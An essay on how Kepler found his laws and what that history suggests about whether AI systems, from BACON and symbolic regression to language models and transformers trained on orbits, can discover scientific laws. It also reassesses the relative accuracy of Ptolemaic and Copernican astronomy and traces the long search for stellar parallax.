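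Walsh (1962), in *Whewell and Mill on Induction*, judges that much of the dispute was about words. He argues that the remaining disagreement was about what observers are given to start with, which neither man explained adequately. In Kepler's case, what he was given is fairly clear, and it counts against Mill. Unlike the navigator, who sees the coast, Kepler never saw Mars's path. Brahe had recorded directions from a moving Earth, and turning them into positions in space took a theory of the Earth's orbit and several years of work.

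The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this objection in *Kinds of Reasoning*. Mill, he wrote, seemed to imagine that Brahe's observations had given Kepler all the positions of Mars in space, and had "certainly never read" the book on Mars. Peirce divided scientific reasoning into three main kinds. Deduction draws out what the premises already imply. Induction estimates a proportion from a sample, as when a buyer judges a ship's cargo of coffee from a hundred beans. In retroduction, more often called abduction, a scientist provisionally adopts a hypothesis because tests would eventually expose it if it were false. Chemists reason this way when they treat a substance as an element because nobody has broken it down.

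About a century before Patel raised the idea that Kepler was guessing at random, Peirce argued against it. He called Kepler's work on Mars the "greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed". At every stage Kepler had a theory that was roughly right, and he changed it only for a good reason. Peirce concluded that the ellipse therefore stood on "a totally different logical footing" from the same curve "struck out at random", even if both fitted the observations perfectly.

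Peirce relied on the *Astronomia Nova*, in which Kepler rearranged the story of his research. That weakens Peirce's evidence less than one might expect. The book partly hides how early Kepler turned to physics, so his actual research seems to have been at least as guided as the research it describes.

It is less obvious that a hypothesis becomes more credible because its author had reasons for it, since a curve's origin doesn't affect how well it fits the data. But many curves may fit the same data. Newton disliked guess-and-test reasoning for this reason, according to *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables*, and probably had it in mind when he remarked that Kepler had guessed the ellipse. Brahe's observations could not rule out other ovals close to the ellipse, so a random search would have found many that fit about as well. Kepler needed something besides the fit to choose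 between them, and Peirce is right that it had to come from his reasoning. The third law fits so closely, and its formula is so simple, that its origin hardly matters.

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher N. R. Hanson used Kepler to argue that discovery has a logic of its own. He adapted a pattern of inference from Peirce, in which a scientist meets a surprising fact, sees that a certain hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so has reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Because the hypothesis already appears in the middle step, the pattern can explain why Kepler thought the ellipse deserved a test, but not how he came to think of it. So a lucky guess would fit the pattern as well as a clever one.

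### Programs that found the third law

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a Nobel laureate in economics, thought that discovery was ordinary problem solving, a search through possibilities with the help of rules of thumb. With Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and others, he wrote a series of programs called BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, to find laws in tables of numbers. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (1983), Bradshaw, Langley and Simon called Kepler's third law "a product of pure Baconian induction" because no theory at the time fixed the form it should take.

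The BACON program divides one quantity by another if the two rise together, and multiplies them if one rises while the other falls. It treats each result as a new quantity and stops when it finds one that stays constant. The first version, BACON.1, received the distances D and periods P of three imaginary planets, and the table shows how the rules work on them.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
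|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so in the third step it multiplies these two and reaches Kepler's third law, that D³/P² is 1 for every planet.

Heeffer was not impressed. BACON's designers admitted that they had made up the numbers to fit the law exactly, and he found another formula that fits them equally well:

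P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10.

A formula like this can fit any three points, so the objection is a stronger criticism of the made-up data than of the method. Data from real planets would have ruled out the alternative, because it gives Mercury a period of about minus nine days.

BACON.3 did use the real distances of all six planets. It worked out how many degrees each planet moves around the Sun per day instead of using the period. Heeffer objects that Kepler printed no such table, but this is a minor difference, since dividing 360 by the daily motion gives the period in days. The selection of data is a bigger problem. The distances are "scarcely data", as the Tufts notes put it, because Kepler had to infer them from observations using his theory of the orbits. BACON started from the results of Kepler's seventeen years of work, with everything irrelevant already removed.

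Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, nevertheless claimed that such programs began with "essentially the same initial conditions" as the human discoverers. He conceded later in the paper that a scientist needs suitable data before looking for a formula, and compared this to a rabbit stew recipe that begins with catching the rabbit. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, named BACON among the AI programs that skip the work of making sense of a situation. They wrote, in a passage Harkness quotes in *Salient Sentence Summary*, that BACON works only with "hand-picked, pre-structured data" and that its designers had unintentionally relied on hindsight. Kepler, by contrast, had many kinds of data and many ways to read them.

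Heeffer's best example of what hindsight can hide comes from refraction. BACON found the correct law, which relates the sines of the angles, after its designers told it to look at sines and supplied accurate values. Kepler had a medieval table by Witelo, which was almost a copy of Ptolemy's. For light entering water, every entry in Ptolemy's table fits the formula

r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²,

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues, both measured in degrees from the perpendicular. The formula is wrong. When light arrives at 80 degrees it gives 50, and the true angle is a little under 48. Someone in antiquity had evidently smoothed the measurements into a neat arithmetical pattern, and a program looking for the best fit would have taken the pattern for a law of nature. Kepler noticed that the steps between Witelo's figures changed by exactly 30 arcminutes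 each time, and concluded that Witelo had tampered with them. He still did not find the law, but he knew better than to trust a perfect fit.

Modern formula-finding programs are much closer to random guessing than BACON was. Many begin with a batch of random formulas, keep those that fit best, and alter and combine them to make the next batch. *Kozax* (2025) tested three such programs on real data for Kepler's third law and Bode's rule, and on simulated data for Newton's law of gravity. One of them, PySR, found the accepted formula in all three cases. Bode's rule is largely a coincidence, but you couldn't tell that from PySR's score.

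The program in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) received the periods (T) and distances (a) of 13 planets and dwarf planets and looked for any combination that stayed the same for all of them, without being given a quantity to predict. It found T²/a³. Its designers had still chosen the two variables and the units in which this ratio equals 1.

AI-Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues published in 2023, combines a formula search with a theorem prover. The prover helps to choose between formulas that fit the data about equally well by checking them against a list of physical assumptions. For Kepler's third law, those assumptions include Newton's law of gravity. This is a sensible way to use AI in a mature science, but it reverses the historical order, since Newton used the third law to work out how gravity weakens with distance.

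A related system, AI-Noether, attempts something more like Newton's step. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems and Canonical Knowledge* (2025) describes tests in which the system was given Kepler's third law and an incomplete list of assumptions, and had to supply the missing ones. With two or three assumptions removed, it succeeded in five of ten cases. It solved all four cases where the law of gravity was still on the list, but only one of the six where it was missing.

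### People with the bare numbers

Simon also gave Kepler's problem to people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon gave fourteen volunteers the planets' distances and periods as two sets of numbers, without labels or any hint of where they came from. They asked the volunteers to find a law that described the numbers, and tape-recorded them as they worked. Four found that one quantity varies as the 3/2 power of the other, and a fifth came very close.

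The volunteers' success is better evidence than a program's, because nobody had given them rules written with this law in mind. (Bradshaw and colleagues say they debugged early versions of BACON mainly on Kepler's third law and two others.) More than a quarter of a small group found the exponent in a laboratory, which suggests that finding it is not especially hard and can hardly be what held Kepler up for so long. But the volunteers knew that the two sets of numbers were related and that there was a law to find. Kepler had to work that out while also considering solids, musical intervals and the planets' fastest and slowest speeds.

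### Language models that look for laws

Asking a language model to rediscover the third law would prove very little, since the law appears many times in its training data. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by changing the laws. A test called NewtonBench, for instance, makes gravity weaken with the 1.5th power of distance instead of the square.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 118 problems in current research across six disciplines. They first measured how much the models had memorised by giving them only the names of the variables and asking for the best published formula. All fourteen models could reproduce it for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised the most, at 44 per cent.

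In one half of the test, the models received real data and had to find a formula that predicted further data well. A score of 50 meant matching the best published formula. GPT-6 averaged 51, GPT-5.5 averaged 50, and the other twelve averaged below 50. The best models therefore roughly matched the specialists, on problems that Huang and colleagues had chosen partly because the published laws left room for improvement.

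In the other half, the models ran simulated experiments to find a hidden law, which was a published formula with new terms added. A score of 50 meant finding only the published part, and 100 meant finding the whole law. GPT-6 averaged 72 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59, so they often found structure they could not have memorised.

A close fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak in the response, that does not exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the one with the better fit also did better on scientific validity only 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

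The weaker models mostly had trouble choosing among their formulas. They found some as good as those of the leading models, but submitted worse ones. Letting a model make several attempts and pick its favourite achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. This supports Tao's view that ideas have become easy to produce and the hard part is now evaluating them. Kepler may have had similar trouble, since he ranked the musical harmonies above the third law.

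These models had more help than Kepler did. They received cleaned data, named variables and a description of the scientific problem, and every problem already had at least one published formula that worked reasonably well. According to *LLM-Feynman* (2025), background knowledge separates scientists like Kepler from programs that merely fit curves. Language models have a great deal of it, but the same paper warns that they tend to produce formulas that sound plausible but make no physical sense.

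### AlphaFold and the price of data

Building the "verifiable data bank" that Patel's condition requires can be the most expensive part of a discovery. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nielsen made this point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Many people regard AlphaFold as AI's greatest success in science, but Nielsen said that it "really isn't about AI", or at least that AI was a small part of it. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of shapes that laboratories had worked out with X-rays and other methods. He estimated that scientists had spent decades and several billion dollars on some 180,000 structures before anyone fitted the model to them.

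The Danish crown had made a similar investment in Brahe's island observatory long before Kepler saw Brahe's data. For language models to repeat Kepler's success in other fields, someone will first have to pay to collect comparable data, which will cost as much however easily the models generate guesses.

Nielsen also called AlphaFold's AI "very impressive" and said that structural biologists were shocked by the advance. Their shock was reasonable, because AlphaFold beat all the other groups by a wide margin in the field's 2020 prediction contest, even though the Protein Data Bank was open to everyone. Kepler similarly shared his data with a rival, since Longomontanus had worked with Brahe's observations for years before Kepler arrived and had struggled with the motion of Mars. Longomontanus published his own planetary theory, built from circles, in 1622, thirteen years after the *Astronomia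 Nova*.

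## Whether Copernicus predicted the planets worse than Ptolemy

Tao and Patel both said that Copernicus's system was nearer the truth than Ptolemy's but made worse predictions. Much of their argument depends on this claim. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* quotes the economist N. Gregory Mankiw, who used the same claim in 1990 as a parable for macroeconomics. Historians can test the claim because the old predictions survive in print and modern astronomers can calculate where the planets were.

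### Errors in the old tables

To find out where Mars would be next month, sixteenth-century astronomers usually consulted an ephemeris, a printed list of daily positions. Its maker had calculated the positions from general tables, which someone else had calculated from a theory. The standard tables for Ptolemy's theory were the Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers in Toledo compiled in the thirteenth century. Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic Tables, based on Copernicus's theory, in 1551.

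Owen Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared two leading ephemerides with the planets' true positions. Johannes Stoeffler's was based on the Ptolemaic Alfonsine Tables, and Johannes Stadius's was the first major ephemeris based on Copernicus's numbers. The largest errors were about the same size in both traditions. Stoeffler's positions for Mars were sometimes wrong by 5 degrees, and in 1625 Kepler found the Copernican positions wrong by nearly as much.

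Errors that large were rare. In the Alfonsine Tables they lasted a few weeks and came back every 32 years, the time Mars takes to make almost exactly 17 circuits. Gingerich thinks nobody had noticed them for centuries. Typical errors are a fairer test. Between 1564 and 1601, Brahe often wrote both predictions beside his own observation in his notebooks, and Inference has collected every case. The table gives the results for longitude, a planet's position along the zodiac, with the median of the individual entries as the typical error.

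| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Typical error, Ptolemy | Typical error, Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1°1′ | 29′ |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 38′ | 39′ |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 3°0′ | 53′ |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1°1′ | 18′ |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 1°16′ | 11′ |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 9′ | 17′ |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 32′ | 31′ |

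Copernicus was closer in 147 of the 210 comparisons for the five planets. Ptolemy was closer in 115 of the 189 comparisons of latitude, a planet's distance north or south of the Sun's path. Tao's "much less accurate" is therefore wrong, and so is the milder claim in Patel's introduction.

The counts exaggerate the amount of independent evidence, because Brahe often made a series of comparisons within a few weeks. For example, fifteen of Ptolemy's sixteen wins for Saturn come from the first four months of 1600, and his margin was never more than 5 arcminutes. Both systems failed badly for Mars in August 1593. On the 10th, Ptolemy's prediction was more than 5 degrees ahead of the planet and Copernicus's was more than 4 degrees behind.

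Inference concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer Copernicus, and that other reasons need not have played a part. This goes too far, because Brahe knew these comparisons better than anyone and never accepted that the Earth moves.

Copernicus's advantage also probably had little to do with the Earth's motion. He had corrected his values with his own observations, while the Alfonsine Tables still used almost all of Ptolemy's original values, which were well over a thousand years old. The Prutenic Tables could also do better on lunar eclipses, even though the Moon circles the Earth in both systems. In November 1584 they predicted the middle of an eclipse to within 2 minutes, while the Alfonsine Tables were 81 minutes late. But Michael Maestlin's edition of the Prutenic Tables was 98 minutes late for the same eclipse, so the edition could matter more than the theory.

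The two systems performed alike partly because their geometry was so similar. Copernicus disliked Ptolemy's equant and replaced it with a small extra circle with almost the same effect. Both devices, like Kepler's circular orbit, put Mars's direction from the Sun wrong by up to 7.4 arcminutes. Seen from the Earth, the error is roughly three times as large when the two planets are close together. That is still too small to explain an error of 5 degrees, most of which came from other mistakes the two systems shared, such as measuring from the centre of the Earth's orbit instead of from the Sun.

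### Counting circles

Tao called Copernicus's theory "a lot simpler", but Patel later told Nielsen that it had more epicycles than Ptolemy's. Patel is closer to the truth. Gingerich found that Copernicus needed 18 circles for the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets, while Ptolemy needed 15. Copernicus's total rises to 22 if it includes the slow turning of the orbits' long axes.

Many books give 34 circles for Copernicus and 80 for Ptolemy. The 34 comes from the last sentence of an early sketch in which Copernicus boasted that so few were enough for "the entire ballet of the planets". The 80 is based on the assumption that medieval astronomers kept correcting Ptolemy by adding epicycles to his epicycles. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* still stated in 1969 that each planet had ended up with 40 to 60 epicycles.

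Gingerich found no sign of this. He recalculated the Alfonsine Tables and showed that they used Ptolemy's plain theory, with one epicycle for each outer planet. He then used them to calculate daily positions for three centuries, and these agreed so closely with Stoeffler's that Stoeffler must have used the same theory. Stoeffler was the most successful ephemeris-maker of his day and would surely have known if anyone had improved the theory with extra circles. Astronomers also had little basis for improving it, because hardly anyone in Europe recorded observations before 1450.

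Both Tao and Patel repeated a myth when they said geocentric astronomy had become accurate through centuries of patches. Thomas Kuhn made a similar mistake in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) when he wrote that Ptolemaic astronomy was in a scandalous state before Copernicus. His dispute with Gingerich is narrower than it looks because, according to *Was there a crisis before the Copernican revolution?*, they agree that Copernicus had an aesthetic motive and disagree about how much it mattered.

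### What Copernicus gained

Copernicus's real simplification was in explaining why the planets sometimes appear to go backwards, which a count of circles doesn't measure. Seen from the Earth, each planet normally drifts eastwards among the stars, but occasionally it stops and goes backwards for a few weeks or months before moving on. Ptolemy gave every planet a large epicycle to produce these loops. He also had to match each epicycle's motion to the Sun's, because Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go backwards only when they are opposite the Sun in the sky, but his theory didn't explain why this happens.

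In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to move backward because the Earth overtakes it on an inner orbit, just as a slower car seems to fall back when we pass it. This can only happen when the Earth passes between Mars and the Sun, which puts Mars opposite the Sun in our sky. Venus and Mercury never stray far from the Sun in the sky because their orbits lie inside ours.

The two systems are closely related. To get from the Earth to Mars, one can go from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars:

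(Earth to Mars) = (Earth to Sun) + (Sun to Mars).

The two steps lead to the same place in either order. Ptolemy's large circle for Mars represents the second step, and his epicycle represents the first. For Venus and Mercury, the roles are reversed. He was therefore using the Earth's orbit five times, once for each planet, without recognising it. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, a forum post, notes that Copernicus made the epicycles much smaller. He could do this because the large ones had only been copies of the Earth's orbit.

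Recognising the copies also fixes the order and scale of the planets' orbits. Ptolemy could work out the size of each epicycle relative to its large circle, but he could enlarge or shrink both together without changing any prediction. If one circle in every pair is really the Earth's orbit, those circles must all be the same size, which fixes the planets' relative distances. The table applies this to Ptolemy's own figures.

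| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (large circle = 60) | Implied distance from the Sun (AU) | Modern distance (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 43.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 5.22 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 9.23 | 9.54 |

Ptolemy had good values for the planets' distances in the second century, but he had no way to know that they were distances. Kepler's solids and his third law both depend on these distances, so neither would have been possible until Copernicus recognized them. Copernicus valued this step highly. In a preface that Gingerich quotes, he complained that earlier astronomers had never found the universe's design or "the fixed symmetry of its parts". He compared their work to a body assembled from well-drawn limbs that belonged to different people.

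Brahe's system has all these advantages too, even though its Earth stands still, because the distances between the Sun and the planets are always the same as in Copernicus's system. The podcast episode *Heliocentrism before the telescope*, from Opinionated History of Mathematics, repeats Kepler's comparison with a pair of compasses, which draws the same circle whether you turn the pen or the paper. Around 1600, Kepler wrote that hardly anyone doubted what the two systems had in common, while the Earth's own motion was still in dispute.

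Tao and Patel's shared premise, that Copernicus predicted the planets worse than Ptolemy, therefore needs rewording. Copernicus predicted about as well as Ptolemy overall, somewhat better for the outer planets, and exactly as well as a geocentric rival built from the same numbers. A model rewarded in 1543 for predicting planetary positions would have had no reason from its reward to accept or reject the moving Earth, whereas the original premise implies that it would have learned to reject it. This is a harder problem than the original one, because more accurate observations can correct a ranking that puts the wrong theory first, but no observation of the planets' positions could distinguish Copernicus's system from Brahe's.

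### The Rudolphine Tables and the transit of 1631

Sun-centred astronomy became much more accurate than Ptolemy's only in 1627, when Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables*, 84 years after Copernicus's book. The largest errors for Mars fell about thirtyfold, from about 5 degrees to roughly 10 arcminutes. *Class 3*, lecture notes from Tufts University, calls Kepler's work the first full reconstruction of planetary astronomy since Ptolemy, which implies that Copernicus's was not one.

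Kepler used his tables to predict that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun on 7 November 1631. Nobody had knowingly seen this happen before, and he published a notice asking astronomers to watch for it. He died a year before the date. Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, projected the Sun's image through a telescope in Paris on the day Kepler had predicted. He saw a black dot so small that he took it for a sunspot until he noticed it was moving too fast to be one.

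A transit of Mercury was difficult to predict because the Sun's radius in the sky is about 16 arcminutes, and a larger error in Mercury's latitude could make the predicted path miss the Sun. In Brahe's notebooks, the typical error in that latitude is 33 arcminutes for Ptolemy and 24 for Copernicus. Astronomers could not reliably predict from either system whether Mercury would cross the Sun at all, let alone on which day.

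The transit is strong evidence for Kepler's orbits, including Mercury's, which he had never been able to study as he did Mars's. But it is not evidence that the Earth moves. Suppose the Sun moved around a stationary Earth on an ellipse, while the planets followed Kepler's laws around the Sun. This system would have predicted the same transit at the same time, so astronomers needed reasons from physics or from observations of the stars to reject it.

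### The sky of 1500

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Nielsen to imagine that people in 1500 had invented deep learning but did not yet understand the solar system. They train a model on the motions of the planets, then look inside it to find out what it has learned. Patel thought they would find Ptolemy's epicycles and then more epicycles that nobody had noticed. He said they could go on like this forever, and that it took a human mind to see how everything fitted together.

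The mathematics supports Patel, at least about the epicycles. Any orbit that obeys Kepler's first two laws is the sum of a series of circular motions around the Sun. The table lists the largest of these, with approximate radii for an orbit of size 1 and eccentricity e.

| Part | Turns per orbit | Radius | Radius for Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift of the centre | 0 | 3e/2 | 0.14 |
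| First small circle | 2 | e/2 | 0.047 |
| Second small circle | 3 | 3e²/8 | 0.0033 |
| Third small circle | 1, backwards | e²/8 | 0.0011 |
| Fourth small circle | 4 | e³/3 | 0.0003 |

Copernicus's theory has the first three parts. Adding the next two would leave an error for Mars of about one arcminute as seen from the Sun, as small as the error in Brahe's best measurements. So a model with enough circles could match any observations made without a telescope, and its errors would never force astronomers to find the ellipse. Gingerich thinks astronomers liked the myth of piled-up epicycles because it resembles this kind of series.

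Nielsen replied that the model's users could constrain it. They could keep asking for the simplest possible explanation, or for one that was much shorter but slightly less accurate. The first complicated model would then be an early stage on the way to understanding. The table also supports him, because all the radii depend on a single number, e. If the model is penalized for every number it stores, it can store several fewer by replacing the circles with an ellipse.

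*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly contrasts two ways to predict the position of Mars. One is to draw smooth curves through its recorded longitudes and latitudes. The other is to store a few facts about the orbit, such as its period, eccentricity and orientation, and calculate the positions from them. The paper credits Kepler with greater understanding because he found that a compact model of the second kind could generate Brahe's data.

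Patel was not satisfied. He accepted that a penalty might remove unnecessary epicycles, but he said that at some point the model has to swap the Earth and the Sun, which does not make it more accurate. He doubted that raw gradient descent would do it. (Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It adjusts the network's numbers in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error.)

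He is right that accuracy gives no reason for the swap, since the two steps from the Earth to Mars add up to the same thing in either order. But the swap saves a lot of storage, because a Ptolemaic model has to store the Earth's orbit five times. A penalty on stored numbers would favour merging the five copies into one, and in the merged model the planets circle the Sun. The penalty would still not determine whether the Earth or the Sun is at rest, because Brahe's system needs no more numbers than Copernicus's.

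Nielsen's other example was Einstein, who had to look for a new theory of gravity because Newton's contradicted special relativity. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. There may have been no similar contradiction in 1500. Training a model only on planetary positions would never reveal one, because the model would contain no theory of falling stones or moving ships that could conflict with its astronomy.

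The thought experiment also assumes data that did not exist. Few observations were recorded before 1450, so a model trained in 1500 would have had to learn mainly from tables that Ptolemy's followers had calculated from his theory, and it would therefore have learned that theory.

### A network that found Sun-centred angles

Researchers have since run small versions of this experiment. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet and gave it the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth. The data were simulated weekly positions covering Copernicus's lifetime, 3,665 in all. SciNet worked in three stages:

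1. It converted the two starting directions into two numbers of its own choosing.
2. For each week that passed, it added a fixed amount to each number. It could learn the amounts but could not change the numbers in any other way.
3. It converted the results back into predicted directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth.

Iten and colleagues then found that the two numbers were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although SciNet had received only angles seen from the Earth. They compared this result with Copernicus's conclusion that the Sun is at the centre.

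The result supports Nielsen's idea that a demand for simplicity can change how a model represents the world, but the demand was very specific. Iten and colleagues simulated circular orbits at constant speed, in which the Sun-centred angles grow by the same amount every week, and then required SciNet to use numbers that grow by the same amount every week. They acknowledge that such numbers may not exist for other systems, and that one would then have to search through more complicated rules. The real Mars is such a case because its speed varies.

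SciNet's result doesn't favour Copernicus over Ptolemy either, because with circular orbits Ptolemy's model of Mars uses the same two angles. His large circle turns at the rate Mars goes round the Sun, and his epicycle points in the direction of the Sun as seen from the Earth, which is the Earth's angle plus 180 degrees. SciNet found the two steady motions in Mars's path, as Greek astronomers had. Its predictions were also rougher than this comparison might suggest, with a typical error of up to 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or 1.4 degrees.

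*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test with the same simulated data and a different network, which also found combinations of the Sun-centred angles. In *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets* (2021), a network trained on Earth-centred positions worked on new cases only if the data included the Sun. The paper presents this as a hint that the solar system is Sun-centred. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model would give the same result, because the motion of its epicycles is synchronised with the Sun's.

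### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. It had to predict a planet's next position from its past ones, and its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

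Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it the true force at only 1 per cent of the points and had it predict the rest. They reasoned that how a learner fills in gaps reveals its assumptions. If the model already represented the planets' masses, distances and velocities, it should have needed only a few examples to find the forces.

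The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used PySR, the formula-finding program, to look for the law the model was in effect using. They tried five samples and got five different laws, none of which resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five laws did not include distance. When they instead gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

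Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong and the list of legal next moves right, because it had learned as much about the board as its original task required.

These results are good evidence for Patel's doubt about raw gradient descent. The model had far more data than Brahe and predicted very well, but it still had no single law of force. Kepler also predicted orbits well with a mistaken idea of the force, but his idea was at least the same for every planet, which is why others could criticise it and Newton could replace it.

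Part of the failure may come from how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 steps between −50 and 50 AU, because this gave better predictions than exact coordinates. Each step is about 0.014 AU wide, and in one week the Sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about half that. The force would hardly show from one position to the next, and the model could predict better by recognising the shape of the whole orbit. In that sense its training favoured learning the shapes of orbits, which Kepler described, over learning the force that Newton used to explain them.

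In 2023 work that Vafa and colleagues cite, Pablo Lemos and others recovered the law of gravity from orbital data by building more physics into the network, namely Newton's laws of motion. Their approach is closer to Nielsen's proposal than to Patel's thought experiment, but it requires someone who already knows which constraints to impose, and nobody in 1500 knew Newton's laws of motion.

Two papers from 2026 look more closely at what has to be built into a model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines how a transformer's inductive biases, the assumptions that guide it when the data leave several answers open, affect the physics it learns. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) tests forecasting and force separately. Its models are given 32 positions from an unfamiliar planetary system and generate the next 128. They then learn forces from 25 examples per orbit and are tested on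 424 others. The experiments also change one property of the planetary systems at a time. A model that has only memorised the usual shapes of orbits can forecast well, but it should do poorly when the conditions change.

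## How long it took to verify that the Earth moves

The planets' positions fit a moving Earth and a stationary one equally well, so astronomers who wanted to settle the matter had to look at the stars. In his notes to the Nielsen episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that "ancient Athenians" dismissed Aristarchus's Sun-centred system in the third century BC because it implied that the stars should appear to shift during the year. Nobody measured such a shift until 1838, and Patel counted the gap as a 2,000-year verification loop, his longest. His dates are about right, but no surviving source reports the Athenians' objection. For most of those 2,000 years, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to test the idea.

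### Parallax in numbers

Astronomers call the shift stellar parallax. If you hold up a thumb at arm's length and close each eye in turn, the thumb appears to jump against the background. The Earth's orbit likewise gives astronomers two viewpoints, much farther apart than a pair of eyes.

Imagine a long, thin triangle with the Sun, the Earth and a star at its corners. The short side, from the Sun to the Earth, is 1 AU. The long side, from the Sun to the star, has length d and meets the short side at a right angle. The parallax p is the narrow angle at the star. Six months later the Earth is on the other side of the Sun, and the star appears to have moved by 2p. For a triangle this thin,

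p (in arcseconds) = 206,265/d (in AU).

| Distance of the star | Parallax | Who could have detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AU, about ten times as far as Saturn | 34 arcminutes | Anyone, since it is wider than the Moon |
| 6,700 AU | 31 arcseconds | Brahe, at the limit of his instruments |
| 412,500 AU | 0.5 arcseconds | Bradley in the 1720s, at his limit |
| 721,000 AU, the star 61 Cygni | 0.286 arcseconds | Bessel in 1838 |

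The last angle is about the width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 14 kilometres away.

### What the ancient sources report

The book in which Aristarchus of Samos (about 310 to 230 BC) said that the Earth moves has not survived, but his younger contemporary Archimedes described it in a passage that Thomas Heath gives in *The Copernicus of Antiquity (Aristarchus of Samos)*. The Sun and the stars stay still while the Earth circles the Sun, and the Earth's circle is to the distance of the stars as the centre of a sphere is to its surface. Taken literally, this puts the stars infinitely far away, because a centre has no size. Aristarchus presumably added the comparison because he knew that nearby stars would show a parallax, an apparent shift in position as the Earth moved. He therefore seems to have answered the parallax objection before anyone is known to have raised it against him.

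Heath reports only one objection from Aristarchus's lifetime, and it is religious. Plutarch, writing more than three centuries later, mentions that Cleanthes thought the Greeks should charge Aristarchus with impiety for moving the hearth of the universe. Cleanthes, who headed the Stoic school in Athens, did write a tract against Aristarchus, now lost. But the impiety story is doubtful. According to the historian Lucio Russo, Plutarch's manuscript has Aristarchus joking that Cleanthes should face the charge, and a seventeenth-century editor swapped their roles.

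Aristotle, who taught in Athens, raised something like the parallax objection, but not in reply to Aristarchus, who was born about a decade after Aristotle died in 322 BC. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle argued that if the Earth moved there would have to be "passings and turnings of the fixed stars", whereas the same stars always rise and set in the same places. As Omodeo and Tupikova (2016) point out in *Cosmology and Epistemology*, he also reported a possible answer from the Pythagoreans, who did not put the Earth at the centre. They saw no difficulty in the lack of any visible effect, because even if the Earth were central, people would live half its diameter away from the centre, and that makes no visible difference either.

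In the second century AD, Ptolemy rejected the Earth's rotation for physical reasons. He conceded that a spinning Earth might fit the appearance of the stars, according to the translation in the University of St Andrews' *Ptolemy's hypotheses of astronomy*. But he thought the idea ridiculous, because the ground would outrun clouds, birds and anything thrown, so they would all seem to drift west. Hipparchus, the most influential astronomer before him, had also held that the Earth was still. Heath presumes that Hipparchus did so because epicycles could reproduce the planets' uneven motions and a simple circle around the Sun could not.

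Historians also disagree about how much of Copernicus's theory Aristarchus had. Christián Carman argues in *The first Copernican was Copernicus* that ancient heliocentrism put only the Earth, not the other planets, in orbit around the Sun, so it could not explain the other planets' backward loops or determine their distances. Intellectual Mathematics replies in *Notes on “the difference between Pre-Copernican and Copernican heliocentrism”* that Aristarchus would then have had no reason to propose it.

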